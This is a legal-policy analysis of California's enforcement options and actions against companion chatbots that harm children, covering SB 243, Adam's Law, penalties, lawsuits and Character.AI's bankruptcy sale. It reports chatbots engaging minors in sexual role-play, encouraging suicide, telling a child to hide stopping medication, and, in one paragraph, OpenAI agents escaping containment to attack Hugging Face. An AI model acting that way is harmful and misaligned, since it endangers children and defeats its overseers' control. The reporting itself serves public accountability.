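Bonta could sue an operator that had no suicide protocol. He could seek an injunction and a civil penalty, which Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 17206* (2026) caps at $2,500 per violation. District attorneys and some city attorneys and county counsel can bring the same claim. None of them could win damages for a family through this claim, and a judge would decide the case without a jury.

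The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, and California courts have often counted by victim. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state Supreme Court counted the customers a company had deceived rather than its false statements. If courts did the same here, 200 explicit messages to one child would probably count as one violation.

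### Advertising, nuisance and warning letters

The false advertising law covers untrue or misleading statements that a business makes to sell something. It would apply if a company promoted its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed that the chatbot readily produced explicit role-play. Bonta would not have to show that the role-play itself was illegal, which makes this law especially useful for conduct that SB 243 doesn't cover. But he would need a specific claim, because a statement like "We care about your family's safety" is probably too vague to be false.

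The maximum penalty for false advertising is also $2,500 per violation (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*), and courts can impose it on top of the penalty for unfair competition. Intentionally violating an injunction against false advertising carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation (Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 17535.5*).

Civil penalties can be large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, but there were more than 240,000 violations.

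Public nuisance is a less certain basis for a lawsuit. A nuisance is public when it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the attorney general can ask a court to make the defendant fix it. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court held companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. The companies later settled for $305 million to pay for the cleanup. A chatbot case might seek money for counseling instead.

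But a chatbot harms children in separate, private conversations, unlike lead paint, which stays in a building and endangers whoever lives there next. An operator would argue that these are ordinary product liability claims relabeled as nuisance claims. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court accepted a similar objection when it threw out that state's opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. A nuisance claim also needs evidence of widespread harm, so it would be a poor way to pursue what happened to one 15-year-old.

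Bonta's simplest tool is a cease and desist letter, like the one he sent xAI. It tells a company to stop and usually threatens a lawsuit. No court has approved it, so ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. But a company that carries on after a detailed warning will struggle to claim it didn't know. Under Adam's Law, that could help make a violation intentional rather than negligent, which triples the maximum penalty.

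### Enforcement under Adam's Law

Under Adam's Law, a public prosecutor may seek, for each affected child, up to $5,000 per negligent violation and up to $15,000 per intentional one, plus attorney's fees, according to the enacted text in CalMatters. Among public prosecutors, only the attorney general can get an injunction under this law. A district attorney could probably get one by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, so the restriction may achieve little. Penalties that the attorney general collects go into a special fund for law enforcement by his department, and local prosecutors' offices keep what they win. This helps pay for cases, but it also gives prosecutors a financial reason to prefer rich defendants.

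Families can sue too, for actual damages, attorney's fees and an injunction. The conditions are stricter than under SB 243:

- The child must have suffered actual harm, and there is no $1,000 minimum award.
- Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress".
- Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child.
- The violation must concern the crisis protocol, the default settings, the list of forbidden outputs, or certain other protections for children. A family can't sue merely because the operator skipped its risk assessment or sold the child's data.

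The law gives the right to sue to a child who suffers harm, or to a parent "acting on behalf of that child", but it doesn't specify what happens if the child has died, as in the family it is named after. Parents in that position would probably have to rely on California's general rules on claims that survive a death, or bring a wrongful death claim like the Raines'. If the operator had also breached the suicide protocol rule in SB 243, they would have another claim under that law.

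#### Audits and complaints

Operators must give the attorney general a summary of each audit within 30 business days of receiving it. A company officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the law does not define. The operator then has another 30 business days to hand it over and may redact trade secrets and private information. The attorney general must keep the report confidential but can use it to enforce the law.

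The law's audit section has two versions, and the second should apply because AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors, became law on September 9 (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). That version omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 regulates auditors separately.

Bonta's access is limited because the operator writes the summary that would give him cause to demand the full report, and a bland summary could hide the problem he needs to know about. No audit is due until 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption covers only audits, so smaller operators still face the penalties and the families' suits, and Bonta can subpoena their written risk assessments from July 2027.

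By January 1, 2028, the attorney general must also set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. Complaints could be more useful than the audits for finding small operators. A legislative fiscal analysis of an earlier draft listed the number of operators in the state as unknown and cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide. No office can test all of those apps regularly, but parents can report alarming content as soon as they find it on a child's phone.

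### A case with 1,000 children

Suppose an operator fails to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, and 1,000 children in California engage in it after July 1, 2027. Suppose also that the court finds one violation per child under each law, and that every family had seen an advertisement falsely calling the product free of romantic content.

| Law | Maximum per child | Maximum for 1,000 children |
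|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, negligent violation | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Adam's Law, intentional violation | $15,000 | $15 million |
| Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | $2.5 million |
| False advertising law | $2,500 | $2.5 million |

If the court added the penalties together, the operator could owe up to $10 million for negligence or $20 million for intentional violations. If the operator had also failed to set the default time limits for the same children, that would be another violation, and the maximum penalties under Adam's Law would double. Any damages owed to families would be in addition to these penalties.

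These are upper limits, and a judge could award far less. The judge might object to punishing the same conduct under two or three laws, even though the statutes allow it. The operator would also dispute the number of children. Bonta would need the operator's records to show which users were minors, which of them were in California, and which had such conversations.

The $15 million penalty would be 3% of annual revenue for an operator that brings in $500 million. A company that size might accept the risk if teenagers were valuable customers. The same penalty could put a small companion app out of business. It is more than the $10 million that one bidder offered for Character.AI's app and records, so the state might never collect it. For the largest companies, an injunction forcing them to change the product is probably the greater threat.

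### The gap in early 2027

On a plain reading, the chaptered text seems to leave a gap of 181 days when neither SB 243's child-specific duties nor the new ones apply. The deletion of the SB 243 duties has no delayed start date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, while the new content rules, default settings and risk assessments start on July 1. Eichen and Leong give the same two dates and describe the new rules as replacing the old ones.

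This was probably an oversight. The June version of the bill left SB 243's duties alone, and the trade group TechNet complained about overlap between the two laws, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Deleting the older duties removed much of the overlap, but nobody postponed the deletion to match. A court would have trouble correcting the mistake, because legislators wrote delayed dates into several other sections and left one out here.

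No other bill fills the gap. SB 300 died on the inactive file, as did AB 2023, the Assembly's parallel bill (CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026)). The legislature could restore the deleted duties early in 2027 with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

Several rules remain in force during those months:

- SB 243's suicide protocol rule and its general warnings and notices still apply, and injured people can still sue over them.
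- The age rule in Adam's Law already applies, and the law's penalties are available for a breach.
- The Unfair Competition Law, the false advertising law, the law on harmful matter, and ordinary claims for negligence and defective products are unchanged.

During this period, an operator complies with the age rule if it correctly establishes that a user is 15, even though Adam's Law does not yet restrict what its chatbot says to her. It could owe a penalty if it never tries to determine her age and gives her none of the protections.

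The deletion may also affect conduct from before 2027. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the California Supreme Court restated the rule that repealing a statute ends pending cases that rest solely on it, unless rights have vested or the repeal includes a saving clause. Adam's Law has no saving clause. A company facing a suit over sexual images that its chatbot showed a child in 2026 might therefore argue that the deletion ended the case on January 1. The plaintiff could reply that legislators replaced the duty rather than abandoning it, but the delay until July weakens that reply. This risk gives anyone with a strong claim under the deleted duties a reason to sue soon.

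The six-month gap in child protection matters less in practice than it sounds, because the deleted rule on sexual content never covered most text conversations.

### One conversation on three dates

Suppose a companion character and a 15-year-old girl exchange sexually explicit messages as lovers. The messages include no images, and the character never tells her to do anything sexual in real life. The operator allows teenagers to use the service and knows her age.

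The chatbot's exchange with the girl probably didn't breach SB 243 in February 2026, when Bonta spoke to Reuters. Bonta could have subpoenaed the company and argued that the practice was unfair, or that the company knowingly supplied harmful matter. If the company had advertised the app as safe for teenagers, he could also have sued over the advertising. Each claim carried a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, and only the advertising claim avoided a serious dispute over whether the company had any duty. The girl's parents could have sued for negligence, but they probably had no right to the $1,000 available under SB 243.

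In March 2027, her case will be slightly weaker. SB 243's child-specific duties will be gone, including the one that a prosecutor might have interpreted broadly enough to cover role-play full of sexual commands. The operator knows she is 15, so it will have met the age rule in Adam's Law. Bonta could cite Adam's Law as evidence that California considers this conduct harmful to children, which should help him prove unfairness. The operator would answer that legislators deliberately gave it until July to comply.

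By August 2027, the operator will have to take reasonable measures to prevent outputs such as the character's simulated romantic interest in the girl. If it took none, Bonta could seek an injunction and up to $5,000 for negligence or $15,000 for an intentional violation. He could also add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The girl could sue if she suffered serious emotional distress. The dispute would be over whether the operator's safeguards were reasonable, and an operator that had tested them carefully could still win.

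The dates matter less if the chatbot gave her suicide instructions instead. SB 243's protocol rule applies on all three dates, whatever the user's age, so Bonta could already have based a case on it in February 2026. He would still have had to show that the operator had no real protocol, which one terrible reply doesn't prove. From July 2027 he could also rely on the crisis response duties in Adam's Law.

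## What Bonta's office has done about chatbots and children

In August 2025, Bonta and 43 other attorneys general told AI companies that protecting children was "our highest priority". In September 2026, speaking at a business conference about AI systems that companies had failed to contain, rather than what chatbots tell children, he said that looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic was "a top priority for our office", as Cheng reported in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

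Calling something a priority is cheap. Investigations and lawsuits take staff and can fail, so they are better evidence of what matters most to an attorney general's office. These were the main steps that Bonta and his office took toward AI companies:

| Date | Action | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | Joint letter to twelve companies | Sexual conversations with children |
| September 5, 2025 | Letter to OpenAI, with Delaware | Deaths of ChatGPT users and the safety of children |
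| September 12, 2025 | Support for AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children |
| October 2025 | Agreement on OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI's charitable mission and safety in general |
| January 2026 | Investigation of xAI and cease and desist letter | Sexual images |
| August and September 2026 | Investigation of OpenAI and subpoena | Cybersecurity |
| November 16, 2026 | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Cybersecurity |
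| November 24, 2026 | Objection in Character.AI's bankruptcy, with 41 other attorneys general | Sale of users' chats |

Only the first three are mainly about how chatbots treat children, and none of those could by itself force a company to do anything. The subpoena and the lawsuit were about cybersecurity. Bonta's office may have made other inquiries it never announced, since attorneys general often investigate in private.

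Bonta had described the problem in much the same way three months before he spoke to Reuters. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) quotes him warning in November 2025 about "AI chatbots that take part in sexual roleplay with children".

### The letter to twelve companies

In August 2025, after Reuters revealed Meta's rules on "sensual" chats with children, the attorneys general wrote to Meta and eleven other companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI's maker and xAI (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They also mentioned a lawsuit alleging that a highly sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide, so the letter touched on both kinds of conduct that Bonta later called unacceptable.

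The attorneys general wrote in a fierce tone but made no specific demands. They set no deadline, asked for no documents and cited no particular statute. Their main instruction was "Don't hurt kids", which they called "an easy bright line". An engineer would struggle to apply it when deciding whether a chatbot may help a 17-year-old write a love scene.

They claimed that the companies owe duties to children as consumers, and that the conduct of Meta's chatbots appeared to violate state criminal laws. They added that conduct that would be unlawful for a human "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". California adopted this idea for civil cases the following January.

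The letter's immediate effect is hard to judge. Meta soon introduced controls meant to stop its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm or inappropriate romance with teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. But Meta was also facing bad publicity from the Reuters story and might have added them anyway.

Such letters can matter years later. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out that they have no legal force but put companies on record as having been warned. It gives the example of West Virginia, which was one of 37 states that warned insurers about opioids in 2017 and sued the insurer UnitedHealth over a seemingly related matter in December 2025.

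The attorneys general held themselves to a faster timetable than that. They wrote that social media had harmed children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough".

### Bonta's leverage over OpenAI

Bonta had more leverage when he wrote to OpenAI eleven days later, because a refusal to approve the company's planned restructuring would have hurt it badly. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings both had authority to review changes to its structure. In May 2025, after talks with both offices and with nonprofit groups, the company had dropped a plan to give its for-profit arm more control. By September, it wanted their approval to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders' interests.

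In their letter to OpenAI, Bonta and Jennings cited Adam Raine's death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work", they wrote, according to WHYY. They also asked OpenAI to "amplify safety" while the review continued, according to *Too Much Chatter?*, a law firm's summary of the letter (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025).

Eighteen days after sending the letter, Bonta told Bloomberg News that he was "encouraged". Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reprinted the interview. Bonta had met Sam Altman and other executives that month and thought Altman was "authentically committed" to fixing the problems. He also wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages. He accepted that no company could make a perfect product, but said Adam's death had been avoidable.

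OpenAI began announcing changes on the day the Raines sued, before Bonta sent his letter, so it is unclear how much the letter added. Bonta himself noted that the company had another incentive to make changes, because his office was reviewing its restructuring.

Bonta let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025, after the company signed a memorandum of understanding with his office. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board kept the power to stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to continue taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Bonta can hold the company to that commitment, but it is vague. OpenAI had just introduced parental controls, so it could "continue" without doing much more, and the commitment doesn't specify how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal 15-year-old.

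The approach also applies only to OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Character.AI did not begin as charities, so Bonta has no comparable say over their structure. To press those companies over children, he has to use consumer protection law, criminal law or the chatbot statutes.

### His support for AB 1064

Bonta announced his support for AB 1064 on September 12, 2025, two days after the state Senate approved it, when only Governor Newsom's decision remained. In a statement from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta called the bill "a much needed first step". Newsom thought it went too far and vetoed it a month later.

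The bill would have let Bonta seek much larger penalties than he can now. According to Singer and colleagues, he could have sought up to $25,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $15,000 under Adam's Law and $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. The bill would also have covered more kinds of conduct than he mentioned to Reuters. For example, it would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of providing therapy, or of putting agreeing with the child ahead of the facts or the child's safety.

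But the state did not plan to enforce it on a large scale. In August 2025, a Department of Finance official told a Senate committee that Bonta's department would need $280,000 in the first year and $507,000 a year after that, Government Technology reported. The money would pay for one deputy attorney general, one legal secretary and consultants. The $507,000 is about 0.04% of the department's annual budget. One lawyer could handle complaints and perhaps prepare one large case, but could not monitor the whole industry.

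Backing the bill was still a substantial step for Bonta, because it was the strictest proposal available, much of the technology industry opposed it, and he was negotiating with OpenAI at the time. The veto left him with the much narrower SB 243.

### The letter that California did not sign

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent AI companies a more detailed letter, the one that listed parents' reports of chatbot behavior. California did not sign it, according to the full list of signatories in the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Gizmodo noted that both California and Texas were missing.

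The letter was mainly about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or reinforce false beliefs. The attorneys general also described a chatbot that told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and how to hide this from the parents. Unlike the August letter, this one contained practical demands:

- robust safety testing
- clear warnings to consumers
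- procedures for recalling a product
- a separation between decisions about revenue and decisions about safety

The attorneys general asked the companies to arrange meetings and commit to changes by January 16, 2026. They warned that inadequate safeguards might violate state law.

It is not clear why Bonta didn't sign the letter. His recent agreement with OpenAI doesn't explain it well, because Jennings had negotiated over the same restructuring and she signed. The letter's coverage of adults as well as children doesn't explain it well either, because his own letter to OpenAI also covered both. He may have disagreed with a particular demand, or his office may have missed the signing deadline.

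Bonta's absence from the letter had little legal effect, because the companies received the warning anyway. But it suggests that he did not use every opportunity to press them on chatbots and children. One of the five cases listed in the letter was the suicide of a 16-year-old from California.

### The xAI investigation

Bonta acted much faster on sexualized images. On January 14, 2026, he announced an investigation into reports that people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to create thousands of sexualized images of women and children without their consent (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, January 14, 2026). He sent a cease and desist letter two days later.

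The letter was far more specific than the one he had signed in August. Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing sexually explicit images of people who had not consented or who were minors, and stop helping others do so. According to the California Attorney General's Office, he cited the civil law on sexual deepfakes, the criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and private sexual images, and the Unfair Competition Law. He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem.

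He had several advantages that he would lack in a case about conversations:

- The law on sexual images of children is old and strict. No comparable law clearly forbids a chatbot from writing a sex scene with a 15-year-old.
- Grok's images were circulating on the social network X, where anyone could see them. A child's chats are private, and her parents may never find them.
- xAI had promoted a "spicy mode" that produced explicit content, so it could hardly claim that sexual output was an accident.

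One analysis found that more than half of 20,000 images Grok generated between Christmas and New Year's showed people in minimal clothing, and that some of these people appeared to be children. The figure does not measure how many images were illegal, because minimal clothing is not the same as sexual conduct.

Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped when he spoke to Reuters, almost four weeks after the letter's five-day deadline had passed.

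### Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, for allegedly preying on children and leading them to harm themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first case of its kind brought by a state.

Coleman's allegations closely match what Bonta told Reuters about six weeks later. He alleges that the product encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual conduct, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Coleman's complaint also refers to the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old who had used the platform.

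Coleman alleges that Character Technologies told families its service was safe and appropriate for minors, and did not disclose that its characters might claim to be real when talking to children (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). He also alleges that the company lacked meaningful age checks and effective filters. He relies partly on Kentucky's general data privacy statute (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*). Under this theory, a state may not need a special law on chatbots, because it can argue that a company misled parents about the risks or mishandled what their children told it.

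Coleman wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged conduct. The profits could matter more than the penalties if a product earned a lot from teenagers, but Character.AI was losing money by the time it went bankrupt.

The company said it was disappointed, because it had been talking to Coleman's office for months. It pointed out that it had already stopped users under 18 in the United States from having open-ended chats, which it said went much further than the law required. This change weakens the case for an injunction, since a court is less likely to forbid something a company has stopped doing, but it is not a defense to the claim for penalties over earlier conduct.

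Kentucky Attorney General Coleman's complaint also quoted a demand by the Walt Disney Company that Character.AI remove Disney's characters. In it, Disney alleged that the chatbots were "known, in some cases, to be sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children. Disney later bid for some of Character.AI's technology.

### The OpenAI investigation and lawsuit

Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI oversight program in his office. His strongest actions against an AI company came later that year and did not concern children.

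In August, he announced a formal investigation into what he called the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's AI agents had got out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cheng reported that the agents did no serious damage. Bonta told the business conference that the work was "all hands on deck", and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at about the same time.

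On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The announcement describes the case as one about cybersecurity incidents.

The suit still matters for chatbot companies because Bonta sued OpenAI despite having good relations with it a year earlier, in 2025.

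A case about escaped AI agents requires staff who understand how companies test and contain their models. They would be just as useful in a case about children, which would depend largely on whether a company's own tests had revealed the danger. Jenner & Block expected other states' attorneys general to follow California's in hiring people with AI expertise. If they do, states could share the technical work, as they already do in large consumer cases.

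### Why California did not sue first

Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over a chatbot's treatment of children, though California might have seemed more likely to. Character.AI was a California company, one of the best-known deaths was of a California teenager, and Bonta had been writing to the industry since August 2025. There are several possible reasons he didn't sue first.

Bonta's office can take years to file a lawsuit. In May 2026 it sued the company formerly known as 23andMe, a genetic testing business, over a data breach the company had confirmed in October 2023. The office had begun investigating with other states in 2023. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement, Consumer Relief with Mortgage Servicer* (2026), which reproduces several of that spring's announcements, describes this history. By that standard, a lawsuit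 over chatbot conversations that came to light in 2025 would not be late until 2028.

But Bonta can move quickly. He sent xAI a cease and desist letter two days after announcing an investigation of the company, and he sued OpenAI about three months after announcing an investigation of it. The time needed for an ordinary case explains only part of the difference.

Bonta's work on children's online safety went beyond chatbots. California was already suing Meta and TikTok, which it accuses of deliberately designing their platforms to addict young people. Bonta's office was also defending the state's law on addictive feeds in federal court, and he had sponsored a 2025 law that puts warning labels on social media.

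Legal uncertainty is probably a better explanation. Bonta could easily have lost a case over explicit text role-play in early 2026, and a loss could have set a bad precedent just as the legislature was working on a stronger law. A claim like Kentucky's, that the company misled parents, would have avoided some of this difficulty.

Children's online safety was a priority for Bonta's office, but enforcing the law over chatbot conversations seems to have ranked below social media addiction, sexual images and, by late 2026, cybersecurity. That order could be reasonable, because far more children used social media than companion apps when the state began its cases, and a failure to contain advanced AI could harm everyone. It is harder to reconcile with what the attorneys general wrote in August 2025 about watchdogs that move too slowly.

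### Character.AI's bankruptcy

By the end of 2026, Bonta was in court over who could own children's conversations with chatbots.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company planned to sell its assets in two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the technology, but not the app or users' chats. Other bidders could compete for the app.

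The app came with private records of what users had told characters who posed as friends, therapists and physicians about eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The chats were linked to users' profiles and IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where someone is. Giella explained in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026) that they were also linked to risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. A list of teenagers whom a company had flagged as at risk would be useful to anyone trying to blackmail or groom them.

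#### What the states asked for

By the start of November, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any sale of user data. The 48-page form contract for bidders contained none of them, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect customers.

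Under federal bankruptcy law, a company that promised customers it would not transfer their personal information can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the promise or a judge approves it after the appointment of an ombudsman. The judge may not give that approval if someone shows that the sale would violate other laws, including state laws. This rule gave the attorneys general a real chance of changing the deal.

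On November 14, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as lead bidder for the app, at $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character Technologies asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections and did not limit how it could use or resell the data.

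Bonta announced on November 24 that he and 41 other attorneys general, from both parties, opposed the sale. He said Character.AI had promised consumers it would not sell their data, and that selling it was "illegal under federal and California law". The coalition argued that state law barred the sale of personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats users wrote as minors. It also argued that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require.

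In that last argument, Bonta used the chatbot laws in a way legislators may not have expected. He could ask the judge to make compliance a condition of the sale without proving that any particular conversation broke the law, and before a new owner had done anything wrong.

The company said that its privacy policy still protected users, who could delete their accounts or export their data. But a child who had stopped using the app might not know that it was for sale. The states also warned that the proposed terms would not require a buyer to honor deletion requests.

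#### The auction

The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. After that became public, the ombudsman and the US Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog withdrew their objections to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, and the judge approved it in that role, according to Giella.

Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a much higher bid, worth more than $32 million in total. Character.AI announced the result on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company said that "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" would go to the buyer. It also disputed reports that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said Smirks and Pangs would keep the app running and needed the records so that existing users could keep their characters and chats.

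The table compares the states' main requests with the position after the auction.

| What the states asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leave children's conversations out of the sale | The company says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data |
| Leave out other sensitive information | Adults' chats and account information go to the buyer |
| Hold the buyer to the original privacy promises | The buyer has publicly committed to high privacy standards |
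| Reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder | The judge approved it, and it won |

The exclusion of minors' accounts is the clearest gain for children in any of Bonta's actions on chatbots, if the final contract matches the company's description. The coalition had asked for it about a week earlier, and the original deal put no such limit on the buyer. The states probably deserve much of the credit, though the ombudsman may also have pressed for it, and a buyer has its own reasons not to want two million children's private information.

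The exclusion may not cover everything that minors wrote. A girl who was 17 when she confided in a character in 2025 may be 18 now. She would then no longer be an "under-18 user", and her old chats could go to the buyer with her account. The states had asked for protection for anything that users wrote as minors. The exclusion would also miss a 15-year-old who registered as an adult, unless the company has worked out her real age.

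Someone must also decide what happens to the children's chats that the buyer doesn't take. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that families and states need to prove what the chatbots said. The best solution is probably to keep them under court supervision, with no commercial use, until the lawsuits are over.

Bankruptcy makes those lawsuits harder to collect on and automatically pauses most private suits against the company. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer protection laws, so Kentucky may still win an injunction or a penalty. But it would have to seek payment through the bankruptcy court alongside other creditors. Buyers in bankruptcy sales also often get the assets free of most claims against the old company. A California lawsuit over Character.AI's past conduct would therefore be worth much less now than a year earlier.

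The sale still needs approval from Judge Brendan Shannon, who has scheduled hearings for December 7 and 8. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase, Immersive Holdings is next in line to buy it. Character.AI expects to close the deal around December 31, so the new owner would become the app's operator one day before the age rule in Adam's Law takes effect.

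## Objections from free speech, privacy and federal law

Most people who object to California's chatbot laws dislike the conduct they target as much as Bonta does. Some doubt that a state may forbid it the way these laws do. Others think the rules burden adults and teenagers too much, or want Congress to decide. The free speech objection is the most dangerous for Bonta, because a company that wins on it may not need any other defense.

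The First Amendment generally stops the government from restricting speech because of its content. Courts uphold such a restriction only if it serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. Governments usually fail this test, called strict scrutiny. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, however, and in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) the Supreme Court let states keep from minors some sexual material that adults may buy. Bonta therefore has strong legal support on sexually explicit conversations with minors, but no comparable Supreme Court precedent on conversations about suicide.

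### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the best-known test case in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Garcia alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI and fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that he died moments after his last exchange with the character (Brittain, 2025).

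She sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before they started Character.AI, and Google later rehired them, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case on two free speech grounds, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The company argued that courts have consistently rejected claims that blame media companies for harmful speech, even when a minor's suicide allegedly followed. It also argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbots' output, and that Garcia was asking the court to change that output.

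The free speech objection has support in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. But unlike a record, which plays the same songs to everyone, a chatbot can respond to a user who says he wants to die.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center reported. But she said she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

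The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about the ideas it expressed. Conway also allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices, and kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

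Garcia alleged that the company had broken a Florida law against simulating sex online with a minor, conduct very close to what Bonta later called unacceptable. An obvious difficulty was whether a text conversation can count as simulated sex. Conway found that both sides had offered only unsupported assertions on this question, and she left it for later.

Conway never decided the issue because the parties agreed to settle, as a court filing showed on January 7, 2026. Her court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News, and the terms were not immediately available. Nearly a week later, the company and the families' law firm said they would keep working together on youth safety.

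The settlements may have been good for the families, but they left the law unclear because Garcia's case ended before a higher court ruled on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Character Technologies had asked for permission to appeal immediately. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, describes how the group supported that request in order to get such a ruling.

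Conway, a trial judge in Florida, declined to settle the First Amendment question early in one case, and her decision doesn't bind any court in California. Assembly staff later overstated the decision's finality when they wrote that she had "rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense".

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Goldman called Conway's comment about "words strung together" plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. He thought she should have asked who was speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized the ruling.

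Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the opposite view in their July 2026 analysis of Adam's Law. They relied on the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that ChatGPT has no more free speech rights than a toaster, and that restricting it raises a constitutional problem only if it affects the rights of humans. They also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where she suggested that when a platform uses a language model to decide which posts to remove, it isn't clear that any human has made an expressive choice. She wrote only for herself, and about moderating posts rather than chatbots.

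The staff's argument is strongest for a reply that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw. It is weaker where a company has set detailed rules for what its chatbot may say, as Meta did in its 200-page rulebook, because those rules resemble an editorial policy. But to claim protection on that basis, Meta would have to present "sensual" chats with children as its own message, even though it has called the passages that allowed them erroneous.

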